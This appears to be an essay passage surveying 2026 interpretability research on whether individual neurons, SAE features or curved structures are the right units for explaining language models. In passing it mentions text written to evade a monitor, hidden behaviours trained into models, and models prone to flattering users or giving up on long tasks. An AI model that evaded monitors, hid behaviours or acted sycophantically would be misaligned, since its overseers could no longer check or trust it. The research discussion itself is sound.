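According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons, which would make the SAEs largely redundant. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature matched no single neuron, perhaps because the layer had only 512 neurons, too few to dedicate one to Arabic. That would fit Cammarata's account, in which a network with less capacity uses broader categories.

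### Dropping the weak activations

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has a more explicit design. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neuron activations matter. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the rest to zero removes 92.2% of them:

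1 − 320 / 4,096 = 0.922

This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description that covers only those extremes can capture most of what the neuron does. This partly answers the earlier complaint that labels ignore weak activations. But the result concerns how much of a neuron's activity matters, and it would hold equally well if each of the 320 neurons had five unrelated functions.

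Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier components drove it in a given context and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters. Such a neuron can count as having essentially one function because the second is rare, even though the second might be the one an investigator needs to know about.

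Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired.
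- **Writing new text:** a model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than it had anywhere in a ten-billion-token corpus.

The simulation score was 73%, measured as a share of the damage that could be repaired. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and the best possible repair removes 8 of them, a score of 73% means that the activations predicted from the description remove about 5.8. This test is more demanding than checking whether a label fits some examples, because the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's real ones inside the model.

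Random text makes the detection test easier to pass. For a Golden Gate Bridge neuron, even the description "San Francisco" would score almost perfectly. The third test helps a little, because a vague description is less likely to produce an exceptionally strong activation, but a text full of San Francisco landmarks might still produce one.

Other work also supports using neurons as units of causal explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. That is a small circuit, but it also means that grammatical number, which a linguist would call one property, is spread across many neurons.

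### What a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to many inputs and still make the same contribution each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore interpret each neuron by its output vector, using the Jacobian lens, which links directions to the words they promote. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

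One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector, and this negative multiple promotes "John". An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John".

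Whether this neuron carries one concept or two depends on the rule. The same is true of the neuron that grew from "iy":

| Rule for counting | The "John" neuron | The "do it yourself" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Group inputs by subject matter | Two: computer security and the Bible | At least two: words that happen to contain "iy", and home projects |
| Group by the word the neuron promotes | One: "John" | Depends on its output, which its inputs don't settle |
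| Group by what the word refers to | Two: a program and a person | Two, if it still fires on "iy" in a name like "Riyadh" |
| Group by how the responses arose | Unknown without its training history | One: each grew out of the last |

Shone and Dunlap's low figure comes from the second rule. By that rule, a neuron that promoted "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money would also contribute only one thing. The rule is reasonable for explaining how the model chooses its next word, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model has one concept for both kinds of bank, or that it fails to distinguish a saint from a piece of software.

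Millikan's standard helps with the "John" case. If the model has an equivocal concept, something it learned about the program John the Ripper should affect what it infers about the Gospel author, as it would for a person who mistook twins for one man. A neuron can supply a shared name without this happening. It is most naturally described as standing for the word "John", or just helping to produce it, while other parts of the model keep the two Johns separate. One could test this by telling the model, in a long prompt, that John the Ripper has a new version and then asking about the fourth Gospel.

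The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains why its responses ended up together, but it doesn't make them responses to the same thing. On a teleosemantic theory, training could have preserved the response to "iy" because it helped with spelling, and the response to the full phrase because it helped with texts about home repairs. The neuron would then have two functions with a common origin. Counting them as one function because they are related raises the disjunction problem again, since almost any two responses are related in some way.

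The lens also affects the count. Because it has one direction per word, it cannot by itself separate two meanings of the same word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that some of the token positions it averages over are very noisy and corrupt the result, and they developed a version that discards most of these positions. Noise could hide a neuron's second contribution or suggest one that isn't there, so repeating the count with the newer lens would be a useful check.

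### Superposition in one place and not another

If most neurons have one main job, one might conclude that superposition was a mistake. That goes too far. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions:

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 output vectors

That is 112 vectors for every dimension of the residual stream, so they can't all be at right angles, even if every neuron carries exactly one concept.

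In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model but not among its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. One would expect more active components than neurons if the blocks represented extra features in superposition.

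A model still has to store more facts than it has neurons, and Shone and Dunlap's third result suggests how it might do so. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store facts as combinations of simple parts. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to at least two facts. There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons from 1,000, although a model could not use all of these combinations without confusing some.

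Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This matters for the idea of a neuron as a vehicle, because if an output vector meant "John" in one layer and "invoice" in the next, an accurate description of the neuron would also have to specify the layer where its output is read.

### Smaller shares and larger numbers

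The survey by Tigges and colleagues took its sparsity figures from one model. In a reply on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each one, inneratom-ai found how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

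| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The two trends are compatible. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold:

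36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer rose roughly sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600. The loss budget may explain a little more. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error.

These numbers are compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main job, but they show how far that claim is from explaining the model's behaviour. A researcher with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 would still have 286,000 of them to consider for each token. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because it is about how the whole system works, while Cammarata's is about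 what single units respond to.

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons might look selective only because the router sends that expert a narrow range of tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The check hasn't been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

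That model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, so the original finding still holds, but in a weaker form. As of late November, a labelling study to test the 90% estimate was still to come.

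### Results that depend on the text

A neuron has one job only relative to the texts that someone has shown to the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron 221 seemed to be about song meanings, historical dates or pockets, depending on the collection. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar objection to the Goodfire work. Researchers want to interpret models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text is not enough. The post proposes five kinds of text for further tests:

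- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- random words and phrases strung together
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that developers have given special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

Random strings would be a good test of the "do it yourself" neuron, because they could contain "iy" without being about any topic. Jailbreaks matter more for monitoring, because a neuron may do one thing in ordinary text and another in text written to evade a monitor. A survey of ordinary text would then describe the neuron correctly but still mislead people who rely on the survey.

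Neurons have some practical value in harder settings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. On detection, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that SAE features rarely beat a plain probe. In both cases, a unit can be easy to interpret without matching the category a safety team cares about.

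Others doubt that the neuron surveys change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

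### The circle of weekdays

Combinations matter a great deal for some concepts. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. To see why a circle is useful, place Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further round:

Monday: (1, 0)

Tuesday: (0.62, 0.78)

Sunday: (0.62, −0.78)

With the days of the week arranged in a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103° from any starting day, including from Saturday to Monday. On a straight line from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), Saturday plus two would be 8, which matches no day, so reaching Monday would require a special rule.

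No single direction holds this information. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, along the first axis, and other directions either fail to separate other days or don't show that Sunday is next to Monday. Engels and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible. A reducible feature consists of two separate features that either vary independently or never occur together. The circle's two numbers aren't independent, because if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. They also occur together, since both are nonzero for most days.

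They found the circle in GPT-2 by grouping SAE features with similar directions and looking at the activations that each group reconstructed. To test whether models use such circles, they asked two larger models questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Changing only the activation's position on the circle moved the answer towards the corresponding day. By the causal standard that the California swap met, there is a good case for counting the circle as a unit.

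It is less clear how many concepts the circle of weekdays contains. One could count the day of the week as one concept with seven values, or as seven concepts in a useful arrangement. Evans's constraint favours counting Monday separately, because the model can represent different things about Monday and Friday. But "two days later" applies to the circle as a whole, and a list of seven unrelated directions would leave out the structure that makes the arithmetic work.

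### Curves that SAEs cut into pieces

An SAE has to describe a circle with straight arrows. Suppose that activations lie anywhere on a circle of radius one, as they might for the time of day. The SAE has evenly spaced features, and only the nearest one fires. The worst case is a point halfway between two features:

8 features: the point is 22.5° from the nearest, and the squared error is sin²(22.5°) ≈ 0.15

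64 features: the point is 2.8° from the nearest, and the squared error is sin²(2.8°) ≈ 0.002

Each additional feature improves the reconstruction, so a larger dictionary can divide the circle more finely. All 64 features might receive accurate labels, such as "shortly after three in the afternoon". But the number 64 comes from the SAE, and retraining it might divide the same circle in different places. This is one way that separate runs can find the same subspace but different features within it.

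In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of how many characters it has written on the current line, representing the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A family of SAE features covers the curve, each active over a range of counts. The model compares this position with the line's width to decide when to break the line. A log of the separate features would show them switching on and off one after another, but not that they together represent one quantity.

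Curved features could also distort a whole survey. Eric Michaud and colleagues argued in 2025 that an SAE may use a large part of its dictionary to divide up a few curved surfaces, because each division lowers the loss a little. It would then learn far fewer distinct features than its size suggests. They left open how often this happens. If it is common, an SAE with a million features could have good labels for nearly all of them and still miss many concepts.

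Neurons can divide a curve in the same way. Seven neurons might each respond to a different day of the week, and all seven would pass Cammarata's test for having one main job. The share of neurons with one job therefore can't show whether the neuron is the right unit. Tigges and colleagues say their investigation could have shown that the meaningful units were clusters of neurons, or directions and curved surfaces in activation space. They found that individual neurons usually have identifiable roles, but a neuron for Tuesday can have such a role and also be part of a circle of days.

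### Whether there is a fixed list

Features that are planes or curves complicate the list of a network's features, but such a list could still exist. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned whether it does in a 2024 essay. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but questions the stronger claim that a network is made of such features, so that a complete list of them and their connections would explain everything it does. Smith calls this stronger claim the strong feature hypothesis. Evidence that networks represent many things as directions is easy to mistake for evidence of the strong feature hypothesis.

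Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This may be true and may help an opponent win, but nothing in the program represents that thought. The habit results from many parts working together. A language model could likewise have a strong tendency to flatter users, or to give up on long tasks, with no feature for the tendency. Chalmers's distinction between the trait of sycophancy and the concept allows for this. Someone who searched a complete list of such a model's features for "gives up on long tasks" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't do it.

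The best reply is that an explanation doesn't need an entry for every true description. The chess program's code is a finite list of parts, and it fully explains the early queen moves even though no part is about them. A transformer's MLP blocks also have a finite list of parts, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. The surveys indicate that most of these parts have short descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap's audits suggest that the descriptions can help reveal a hidden behaviour. A circle can be listed as a single two-dimensional item.

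This reply supports only a list of mechanisms, which is less than many people wanted from a list of concepts. It also leaves out attention, which isn't made of neurons. And it depends on someone being able to work out what the whole will do from its parts, but the easiest way to discover a chess program's habit with its queen is to watch it play.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the complete list for other reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved, and to describing models' thinking at several levels of abstraction. The team made this change mostly out of urgency, because newer models do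 more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change is therefore not evidence that the list doesn't exist.

The post by testingthewaters suggests testing any such list by asking whether its explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than reading the prompt. The explanation based on the weekday circle can pass this test, because someone can use it to predict how the model's answer will change when the position on the circle is changed and the question stays the same. To explain a model's general habits this well, someone would have to predict from the descriptions of its parts how it will behave on a kind of task it has never been given.
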